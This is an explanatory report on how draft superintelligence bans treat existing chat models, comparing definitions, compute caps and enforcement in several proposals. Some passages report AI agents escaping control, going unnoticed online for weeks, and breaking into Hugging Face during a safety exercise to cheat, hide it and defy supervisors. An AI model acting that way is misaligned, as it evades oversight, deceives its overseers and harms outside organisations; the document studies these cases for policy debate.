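# How superintelligence bans treat existing general-purpose language models

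## What a superintelligence ban must decide about models that already exist

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that would forbid anyone to build or run artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Campaigners, researchers and legislators have written several since 2025, and none is in force. Most of the debate about them concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but the companies that might build them already sell general-purpose models. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Anyone drafting a ban must decide whether these products stay on the market, whether their makers may keep improving them, and what happens if one turns out to exceed the ban's limits already.

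Drafters have answered in different ways, partly because a rule can take hold at several points in a model's life.

### How developers make and release a language model

A developer starts with a network of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, set at random. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network. The network predicts each next fragment of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, fact and programming skill, along with much of what looks like reasoning. The weights are stored in a very large file, and whoever has the file can run the model.

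Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and a compute cap is a legal limit on the total.

A newly pretrained model can continue text well but isn't much help to users. Developers turn it into a product through post-training, either by training it further on example conversations (fine-tuning) or by setting it tasks, scoring its attempts and strengthening whatever led to high scores (reinforcement learning). They can repeat this at any time, so a model released in spring may be noticeably better at programming by autumn, under much the same name and without a new pretraining run. A ban that allows "existing models" to stay in use is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which version it covers.

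Inference means running a model's finished weights to get answers. It doesn't change the weights, but a model usually does better when the provider uses more computing, either by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies at once. Scaffolding is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and links to other copies. A company can turn a chat model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser and a command line and letting it take a long series of actions with little human direction. A rule that covers only training will not stop a company from doing this with weights it finished a year ago.

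A ban must also account for how a model was released. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers run by the provider or a cloud company, and customers only send requests, so the provider can alter the model, refuse a customer or shut the model down. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once many people have, the developer can't recall the copies, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep running and post-training them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US bill, counts both hosting a model for customers and releasing it as open source as "deploying" it, because both provide access outside the developer's own custody. That definition may suit a rule about testing before release, but it obscures a difference that matters for a ban, because a government can order a provider to shut down a hosted model but has no one to give that order to once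 the weights are public.

### The models in service in December 2026

The strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so a ban must decide whether "existing" includes a model that is finished and used daily inside the company but not available to the public.

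A ban on superintelligence assumes that the models people use now fall short of what it forbids, and that gap has been shrinking. On 3 September 2026, the day Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill for a ban, OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Company presidents have an incentive to promote their products, and AGI falls short of superintelligence on the usual definitions. Still, drafters now have to argue that current chat models fall below a ban's threshold, which they could more or less assume in 2025.

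### Five proposals and their standing

The best-known and shortest text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence for the public to sign. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, and the total has since passed 71,000. The petition has no legal force. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

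The statement does not mention models already in use. The press release issued with it, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says the signatories were not asking to slow AI down, but wanted controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education and other fields. It would be odd to read that as a call to switch off ChatGPT, and nearly as odd to read it as an endorsement, because a general-purpose model is hardly a tool for a specific problem. The vagueness did not hurt the petition, and probably helped it win signatures from both Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton. A statute or treaty cannot be vague here, because a company needs to know whether continuing to run its present model is a crime. The people who drafted legal versions of the ban therefore had to decide how to treat existing models.

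The first full treaty text came a month later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published on 18 November 2025, sets out a fifteen-article model agreement between the United States and China that other states could join. It aims to halt dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". No government has adopted the text, and its drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they chose to control AI mainly through hardware because chips, unlike software, pass through a few factories. States would gather their larger chip clusters into monitored sites, and a new international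 organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor how the chips are used.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step towards an international agreement. The group published the text on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented it to Parliament the next day. It is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator brings forward without the government. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, and this one has no government support. Ministers told MLex that it was not the "right approach" and that they were exploring narrower measures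 on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September, still without a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI, defined by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

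*Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take over in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. In the week Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill's text, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

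The last proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, first circulated in 2023. Aguirre argues for closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human AI that is both autonomous and general-purpose, and for building powerful, trustworthy tools instead. Like the petition, the essay is not binding, but it is more explicit about what would remain. In the online edition, Aguirre expects tool AI to be an enormous industry even under compute caps, with plenty of chips still training and running smaller models.

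### Three treatments, and how one ban can use them all

A ban can do three basic things with general-purpose models: leave those already deployed in use, hold new ones near the present level of capability, or treat some existing ones as prohibited.

Leaving models in use is the most common aim and the easiest to defend. Businesses have built products on these models, and people who use them daily would resent losing them because of a danger posed by some later system. Their faults are also better known than those of models that haven't been trained yet. But a model left in use can still become more capable, as explained above, because its owner can post-train it, run it with more compute or build a better agent around it. Some drafters therefore propose a freeze, which lets the model stay in service but forbids changes that make it more capable.

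Another objection comes from the sponsors' own evidence. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* bases its case for a ban largely on incidents with existing AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged systems escaping human control and hacking into other companies. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. A critic can fairly ask why, if these incidents justify banning the next generation of models, the current one should keep running. A supporter of the bill can reply that people noticed and contained these escapes, and that they are a warning to act on while systems are still weak enough to contain. That reply is reasonable for the incidents so far, but it gets weaker as stronger models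 come into use.

A ban that holds new models near the present level needs a way to measure them, and the drafts use two. A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, while a capability ceiling limits what the model can do in tests, regardless of training compute. Either limit makes existing models more valuable, because nothing much better can lawfully replace them. The effect is especially strong under the MIRI draft, which caps training compute below the amount used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. New models would have to be trained with less compute than many models now in service, so the cap is stricter than "near the present level" suggests.

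A superintelligence ban can prohibit an existing model through its definition or its list of forbidden traits, even though no drafter has proposed prohibiting a named product. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not merely a tool. That distinguishes a calculator from a runaway machine, but it doesn't clearly classify an agent that spends a day on a software project unsupervised. According to Roll Call, the American bill bans superintelligence as well as systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Under that wording, a court could find a chat model prohibited because it can deceive people, without finding that it is superintelligent.

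The three treatments can operate on the same product at different times. The British text shows this best. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would come into force three months after Royal Assent, with no exemption for models that exist by then. Suppose a company is hosting a chat model in Britain on that day:

- Running the model stays lawful, so long as it does not meet the bill's definition of an ASI system. If it does meet the definition, deploying or operating it is an offence whatever its age, and on conviction the court must order the forfeiture and, with narrow exceptions for evidence, the destruction of the weights.
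- Training the model further is where the limit on new capability bites. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions against "material" improvement in certain listed skills, which include hacking and human manipulation, and an activity designed to produce such an improvement counts as facilitating the development of ASI.
- Even a company that has broken no rule can lose the use of its model. If the Home Secretary reasonably believes that one of the listed skills has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, an emergency direction can restrict the system for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it.

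Under ControlAI's rules, the same model might be permitted in January, effectively frozen through the spring because its owner is afraid to improve it, and off the market in June. This can happen without a separate chapter on existing models because the rules cover conduct and capability, regardless of a model's age.

The American bill also treats existing models differently over time. The pause would begin at once but apply only to development, so a chat model already on sale would presumably stay on sale. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Once the department has its rules, any company that "builds or sells" advanced AI would need a charter from it, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That would include a company that had trained nothing new since the pause began but still sold an older model above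 the compute threshold. The sponsors also want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems, with destruction reserved for superintelligence itself. Removing capabilities does not fit neatly into any of the three treatments, and it implies that a model would survive in a reduced form. The bill would leave the department to resolve the technical question of whether developers can remove a capability so that a little post-training cannot restore it.

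The MIRI draft keeps current applications available, forbids training above the cap, and forbids any development or deployment of ASI. It also sets a separate, lower limit on post-training, which answers at least part of the question about updated versions. These thresholds can change. The Coalition Technical Body may test new models in order to revise them, and in an emergency its director-general may change key thresholds for up to thirty days. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the body's decisions. A developer deciding whether to build a business on a permitted model would have to plan for the possibility that the limits on its next update might tighten.

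## Checking whether a ban's definition already covers today's chat models

A company that wants to keep a chat model running under a ban has to check first whether the model already counts as superintelligence. If it does, a promise to leave existing models in service offers little protection. Under ControlAI's British bill, an individual who deploys or operates an ASI system faces up to life in prison. No model now on sale is superintelligent in the usual sense, but legislators have written their own definitions, some of them much wider, and a small change in wording can determine whether the same product is banned.

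Anyone can check a wording against a model in four steps:

1. Split the definition at each "and" and "or". Where "and" joins the elements, one missing element takes the model outside the ban. Where "or" joins them, one satisfied element puts it inside.
2. Ask what evidence would satisfy each element. It might be a test score, an incident, a simulated attack or an admission by the maker. If the wording leaves something open (better than which humans, at how many tasks?), try every plausible reading, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer will choose different ones.
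3. Apply the result to the strongest model in its strongest form. That usually means an agent with tools, and it may mean a model that the laboratory uses only in-house.
4. Look at the verb. A ban on developing ASI doesn't touch a company that merely keeps a finished model running, whereas a ban on operating or possessing ASI does.

### How the American definition changed in three weeks

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September 2026, the day they announced their bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one counts. The first covers systems whose cognitive performance would "match or exceed" that of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems capable enough to devise and carry out a plan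 to disempower humanity, and it gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example.

The comparison with people doesn't specify which people or how many tasks. Suppose a tester scores one model against three kinds of people on 100 cognitive tasks. The figures below are invented and only show the arithmetic.

| Compared with | Model does better | About level | Model does worse | Matches or exceeds |
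|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 70 | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| A working professional in the field | 40 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| The best specialist in the field | 10 | 15 | 75 | 25 |

Under the wording of 3 September, a tie counts against the model, so the relevant figures are in the last column. Almost anyone would call 65 tasks out of 100 a broad range, so the ban covers this model if "human" means a working professional. Even 25 might be enough, since "broad" doesn't mean "most" and 25 tasks ranging from tax law to organic chemistry cover many subjects.

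The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, now numbered S.5493, sets a higher threshold. Stan gives its definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Ties no longer count, and "most" presumably means more than half, so the model now has to do better than humans on at least 51 of the 100 tasks. It beats professionals on 40, so the ban would not cover it by that comparison, but it beats an average adult on 70, so by that comparison the ban still would. The change therefore helps existing models a great deal, but whether the ban covers them remains unclear because nobody has said which humans they should be compared with.

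The count also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. A tester who splits mathematics into forty branches and puts all of nursing under one heading will find a model superhuman at "most" tasks sooner than a tester who does the reverse. Both could defend their lists, and a company would probably commission one that favors its own case.

The 3 September summary also covers models that could easily be modified to meet the definition. Without that provision, a developer could sell a model trained to just below the threshold and let customers push it over with a week of post-training. None of the accounts of the introduced text by Stan, the Associated Press or Roll Call mentions the provision. If the sponsors dropped it, courts would judge a model as it stands. If they kept it, the 25 tasks on which the imaginary model ties with professionals would matter again, since modest further training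 could turn many of those ties into wins. Winning all of them would raise the count from 40 to 65, and a model that seemed to be allowed under "most" would be prohibited. For a company with a strong model already on the market, the provision could matter more than the change from "match or exceed" to "exceed".

Summaries can easily mislead readers about which systems a ban covers. The 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes systems that surpass human intelligence but doesn't mention systems that match it. Roll Call's paraphrase of the later text describes AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains", omitting the word "most". This shorthand is reasonable for a newspaper, but the two versions set different thresholds, and a developer can plan only around the statutory wording.

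The catastrophe test also changed. According to the Associated Press, the introduced version covers systems able to plan and execute the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The earlier summary mentioned only disempowerment, but its example of "undermining" the American government sets a much lower bar, since a successful propaganda campaign could do that. Because the introduced version requires the ability to execute the plan, present chat models seem fairly likely to fall outside the test. A model that helps a terrorist with a plan has not carried it out, and nobody has shown a system that could carry out such a plan by itself.

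Ganglani (2026), a software developer, reads the test more widely in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because "or" joins the two definitions, Ganglani says, a narrow model that can design a pathogen would arguably qualify without being generally intelligent. The point about "or" is right and important. The pathogen example fits Ganglani's paraphrase, "capable of causing human extinction or catastrophic destruction", but fits the Associated Press version less well, because designing a pathogen is far short of producing and releasing it.

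Ganglani concludes that no AI today meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, is about a different clause, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' own press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill prohibits those models even if they don't meet the definition of superintelligence, though a court would want better evidence than a press release. Ganglani and Reason can therefore both be right, and a developer who reads only the definition will miss the clause that is more likely to cover an existing product.

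### Whether present models are already AGI

The phrase "match or exceed", applied to a broad range of tasks, comes very close to the ordinary meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whether AGI has arrived is usually a dispute about marketing and definitions, but under the wording of 3 September it would have been a question of evidence in criminal cases.

The most obvious evidence for saying that a ban already covers today's models is a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could present it to a jury as the company's own assessment. The defence would answer that Brockman said "could", and that executives exaggerate. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of Google DeepMind, hold that present models do not yet amount to AGI. They run or advise a company that sells such models, so neither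 their opinion nor Brockman's is disinterested. A "match" wording would predictably lead executives to stop making remarks like Brockman's in public.

People who think today's models already meet the definition can cite the famous mathematical problems that AI has solved, some of which specialists had failed to solve for generations, and the software jobs of a day or more that agents now finish unaided. Few humans could match these results. The case against is that the models' abilities are uneven. Ganglani wrote in October that the best language model "still fails tasks a competent intern handles" and that no current model shows anything close to general superhuman performance. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a collection of benchmarks that Ganglani maintains and the named example is an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Still,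 almost everyone who uses these systems would agree that they make odd mistakes.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the parties say what they are measuring. If AGI means matching humans across the *full* range of cognitive tasks, a model with one persistent weakness doesn't qualify, however good it is at mathematics. If a statute refers to a "broad range" of tasks or to "most" tasks, a model can fail at many of them and still qualify. Under that test, a proof that no human could find still shows that the model exceeds humans at only one kind of task, so it counts no more than outperforming them at bookkeeping.

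The escape of OpenAI's agents, which Sanders used to justify the bill, shows how hard it is to turn events into evidence of general ability. Axios reports that during a safety exercise the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to their assignment. They reportedly tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This took planning, coordination and skill at hacking, but it is poor evidence that the agents could have done the assignment without cheating. A court could learn nothing from it about the dozens of other domains a "most" test would have to cover.

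Under the 23 September wording, a company could concede that its model is AGI and still deny that it is superintelligence, because matching humans no longer suffices. That seems a sensible threshold for a ban on *super*intelligence. Critics can also no longer say that the central definition covers any model as good as a person, although the precursor traits may still cover such a model.

### The British definition and the power of the state

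Section 3 of ControlAI's bill covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage" to national security, provided the danger arises from "its capabilities" to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work. It makes no comparison with human intelligence. The bill defines an "AI system" as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Every chat model meets that definition, so whether the bill covers a particular model depends on whether those capabilities let it cause serious damage to national security.

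A system's mathematical ability and benchmark scores therefore don't affect whether it is covered. Section 3 would not cover a system that outdid every living scientist but couldn't get past the state, though it might cover a narrow hacking system. A reader may find it strange to call a hacking system superintelligence. ControlAI could fairly answer that the ban is meant to prevent danger, and that Parliament has no reason to criminalise exceptional ability alone.

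The five verbs vary in strength. Neutralising the armed forces is far-fetched, but people circumvent the police every day. Because "or" joins the verbs, a prosecutor would pick the easiest to prove, but would also have to prove that the damage to national security could be serious and that the capability in question would cause it. Those two requirements are the main reason the definition doesn't cover ordinary chat models. For example, a chatbot that explains how to avoid a speed camera helps somebody circumvent the police, but no court would see that as serious damage to national security.

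The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. Agents evaded the people who were supposed to control them and then broke into another organisation's systems, but those people were company staff, who are not on the bill's list, and the victim was a private firm. To bring the agents within section 3, an expert would have to testify that they could do the same to, say, a police force or an intelligence agency, with serious results. Testers could investigate that by building a replica of a government network and letting the agents attack it. So testers can investigate whether a model meets this definition, which they can't do with the American catastrophe test.

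Two gaps in the drafting could count against an existing model. First, the definition uses the word "can" without saying under what conditions. A hosted model may refuse to help with hacking as sold but do it well once someone removes the refusals, and a court would have to decide which version is "the system". Second, the definition doesn't say whether the system must work without human help. Elsewhere in the bill, where ControlAI lists precursor skills such as hacking, it requires that the system be able to exercise them "independently", a term it explains at some length. Section 3 has no such word. A defence lawyer would say that "its capabilities" implies independence. A prosecutor would say that the drafters knew how to require independence and chose not to here, so the definition also covers a model that makes a criminal gang dangerous to the state. On the prosecutor's reading, a strong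 general-purpose model with good hacking skills is much closer to meeting the definition.

Courts tend to read doubtful criminal provisions in favour of the accused, and a possible life sentence would give them strong reason to do so here. Today, a chat model in ordinary use probably falls outside section 3. The most capable agents probably do too, unless someone shows that they could beat a state's defences. This may change, because it depends on tests that developers and governments repeat with each new model.

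### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks any one of the three is permitted. A superhuman chess program is highly capable at only one thing. A self-driving car acts on its own and drives well, but it can't draft a contract. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one is general and fairly intelligent, but it has very little autonomy, so the ban wouldn't cover it.

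If the same chatbot is turned into an agent and left for a day to rebuild a company's billing software, it has all three properties in Aguirre's test. The test would then cover it, even though the developer hasn't changed the weights, and would stop covering it if the company took the tools away. The American definition, at least in the accounts published so far, doesn't include autonomy, so it would treat a chat window and an agent built on the same model the same way.

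Under Aguirre's test, a company can keep an existing product on the market by limiting what the model may do alone. The test would have been easy to apply in 2023, when few chatbots did anything between questions. It is harder to apply now that the strongest models are sold largely as agents, because the result depends on what "high" means. If high autonomy means working for a day without supervision and high intelligence means the level of a good professional, the flagship products of three companies arguably meet all three conditions. If high intelligence means beating the best human experts across the board, they don't. Like the other tests, Aguirre's needs numerical thresholds, one for each condition.

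### A definition that sends nobody to prison

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. The programme would help Congress determine the potential of AI systems to reach superintelligence or escape human control. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for, which may include the weights. Those who refused, or who deployed a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

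Under this scheme, a developer needs to know only whether its system counts as advanced and whether it has sent in the paperwork, not whether its model is superintelligent. Officials with access to the model make that judgement, which leads to a report to Congress with policy options, including nationalisation. A vague definition of superintelligence does much less harm here, because a mistaken classification leads to an error in a report rather than a criminal conviction.

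The drawback is that nothing would stop if the testers found what they were looking for. The bill would have the department "develop proposed options" in case superintelligence seems likely to arise, and Congress would then have to legislate. That is too slow for a campaigner who thinks the time between a warning and a disaster may be short. But the bans lack an official body that has examined a particular model and can say how it compares with a definition, and the programme could provide one.

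### Enforcing a definition before the harm

Lawyers and libertarians both dislike definitions based on what a system could cause. Reason complains that the American bill seems to ban systems "for what they could do", whether or not they have harmed anyone. A more careful version of the argument is that the only conclusive proof that an AI can destroy or disempower humanity is that it does so, after which no trial could take place. Any earlier proof is a forecast. Experts disagree enormously about such forecasts, and a criminal court has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, so on this view the definition will lead either to no convictions or to convictions based on guesses.

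American courts can also strike down a criminal statute that fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Reason adds that the bill penalizes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who can't tell whether the ban covers a model may be reckless simply by continuing to work on it.

Supporters of a ban can answer that the law often punishes dangerous capacity. Possessing a bomb is a crime whether or not it goes off, and Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an inspector can weigh enriched uranium, and physicists agree on roughly how much makes a weapon, whereas there is no agreed unit for the ability to disempower humanity. The nuclear analogy therefore supports a ban on some measurable ingredient, with the catastrophe as the reason for the law and not as an element of the offence.

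ControlAI's bill relies partly on measurable capabilities. If a developer trains a model and its hacking ability improves materially, the law presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing an ASI system or helping somebody else to. The prosecutor must still show that the developer gave that risk too little thought, or pressed on in spite of it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. If the developer also ignored government-prescribed precautions, and the lapse is connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The developer can go to prison even if no superintelligence has ever existed and nobody has been harmed. An outcome definition can therefore be enforced before the outcome if the drafters add presumptions about things that testers can observe.

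But those presumptions apply only to development. For deploying or operating an ASI system, there is no presumption and no recklessness offence, so the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally deployed or operated a system that *is* ASI within section 3. This provision covers a chat model that a company finished last year and still hosts, so the critics' argument is nearly as strong for products already in use. The government would more likely use its emergency powers, which require only a reasonable belief about certain skills.

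The bill makes operating an ASI system a continuing offence, which a company commits again each day it keeps the system running. If an official body tested a deployed model and told the company that it met section 3, the company would have fair notice, and anyone who kept the model running the next day could hardly plead ignorance. The bill doesn't set out this sequence, but adding it would make the offence more workable. It would also protect companies, since nobody would face a life sentence for misjudging a question that the government's own testers had not yet answered.

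### Banning something that does not exist

Ganglani objects that the American bill bans "a destination rather than a product", and that a law that jails researchers for building something nobody can define expresses fear more than it provides safety. On this view, legislators should wait until a superintelligence exists, or at least until they know what one looks like.

In its simplest form, this objection is weak, because governments have banned things before they existed. In 2001 the British Parliament made human reproductive cloning a crime, though nobody had credibly cloned a human being. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had done so. A ban is easiest to pass at that point, because no company has a product to defend and no customer depends on it. Chat models are harder to deal with because governments waited until people were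 using them for many tasks, and a definition that might include them gets harder to pass each year.

The part of the objection about definitions is stronger. The cloning law made it an offence to place in a woman a human embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Courts did not have to work out what "cloning" meant, and a doctor would know he or she was committing the offence. The space treaty was almost as concrete. Drafters of a superintelligence ban have no comparable act to name, because nobody knows which training run or modification will produce the thing they fear.

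Drafters don't have to wait, because they can forbid steps they have reason to think lead to superintelligence and accept that this will prohibit some harmless work. Someone training a harmless model has a real complaint about that, and drafters have to reply that the danger is great enough to justify the loss. The definition of superintelligence can't settle that argument by itself. Drafters keep adding something an engineer can measure because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but can't do the same for a model's ability to overthrow a state. The American bill pauses systems trained above a stated number of operations, MIRI's draft caps training compute, and ControlAI would have the government monitor computing power.

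## Setting a training-compute cap near the level of present models

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each chip performs per second and by the run's length in seconds, so an inspector who knows what is in the data centre can check a developer's estimate. But drafters have no theory of how much compute a superintelligence would need, so in practice they set the cap relative to the estimated training compute of existing models.

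The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and adding one to the exponent means ten times as much computing. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose descendants ran the first ChatGPT, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train.

### Five thresholds and the models around them

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer would need no permission for a training run below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to hand over the training code, the data and a compute estimate in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, training would be illegal, though people could keep using older models trained with more compute than that.

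*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and a co-author, also sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. It bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the main limit and doesn't exempt older ones, so it would prohibit the original GPT-4 and every flagship model since. The other draft would let people keep using these models because it prohibits only training above the limit.

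The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, Stan reports. After the pause, firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call, so the compute limit would start as a temporary cap and become a licensing threshold. The European Union's AI Act already uses the same figure to identify models that pose "systemic risks", but it does not ban them.

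Senator Hawley's bill, S.2938, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers who cross it must enter the federal testing programme, but the bill doesn't limit how large a model they may train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends this kind of use, calling compute thresholds one of the best tools available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. The same number wouldn't necessarily make a good prohibition. If a harmless model crosses a testing threshold, its developer loses time and has to open its files to officials, whereas a prohibition would prevent anyone from having the model.

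Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes the highest of the five caps, 10^27 FLOP for training, along with a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a system. An international agency would agree on the limits with the signatory countries, where they would then have the force of law.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Legal threshold | Models at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti treaty: regulation begins | |
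| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring begin | |
| 3×10^23 | | GPT-3 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on training. Miotti treaty: ban on training, possession and use | |
| 3×10^24 | | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4×10^24 | | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5×10^24 | | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | Sanders-Casar bill: pause on development | The original GPT-4 (somewhat above) |
| 10^26 | S.2938: testing and deployment rules | Grok 3 (somewhat above) |
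| 5×10^26 | | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: ban on training | |

Most of the figures for models are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and gpt-oss-120B is an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. Under the MIRI cap, no one, including the original developers, could lawfully train either model again. A company rebuilding R1 from scratch could use only a quarter of the original compute. The American pause would allow the full training run, which would use less than half of its limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025, so the MIRI cap would have prohibited repeating many of the training runs the industry had already completed.

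The models that matter most to users are the hardest to place, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their 2026 flagships. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26. It also found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend 17 months from Grok 4 gives roughly 5×10^27 for a flagship of December 2026, which would be above even Aguirre's cap. That is probably too high for most flagships. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies put a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods, instead of into ever larger pretraining runs. A range from 10^26 to 5×10^27 seems fair for the current flagships, which would put them at no less than 100 times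 the MIRI cap.

### How long a run at the cap takes

Treaty drafters measure chips against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Chips in a real training run spend time waiting for data and for each other, so about half that speed, 5×10^14 useful operations a second, is a reasonable working figure. At that speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Sixteen, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the MIRI draft, would need about four years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for sixteen chips because it assumes that they run at their full rated speed throughout.

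| Total FLOP | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2 weeks | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 | 40 years | 8 months | 2 days |
| 10^26 | 400 years | 6 years | 23 days |
| 10^27 | 4,000 years | 63 years | 8 months |

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, which a university or medium-sized firm could afford. A cap at that level would therefore restrict many organisations that have never built a flagship model, while a cap at 10^26 would restrict only companies that can assemble about 100,000 chips.

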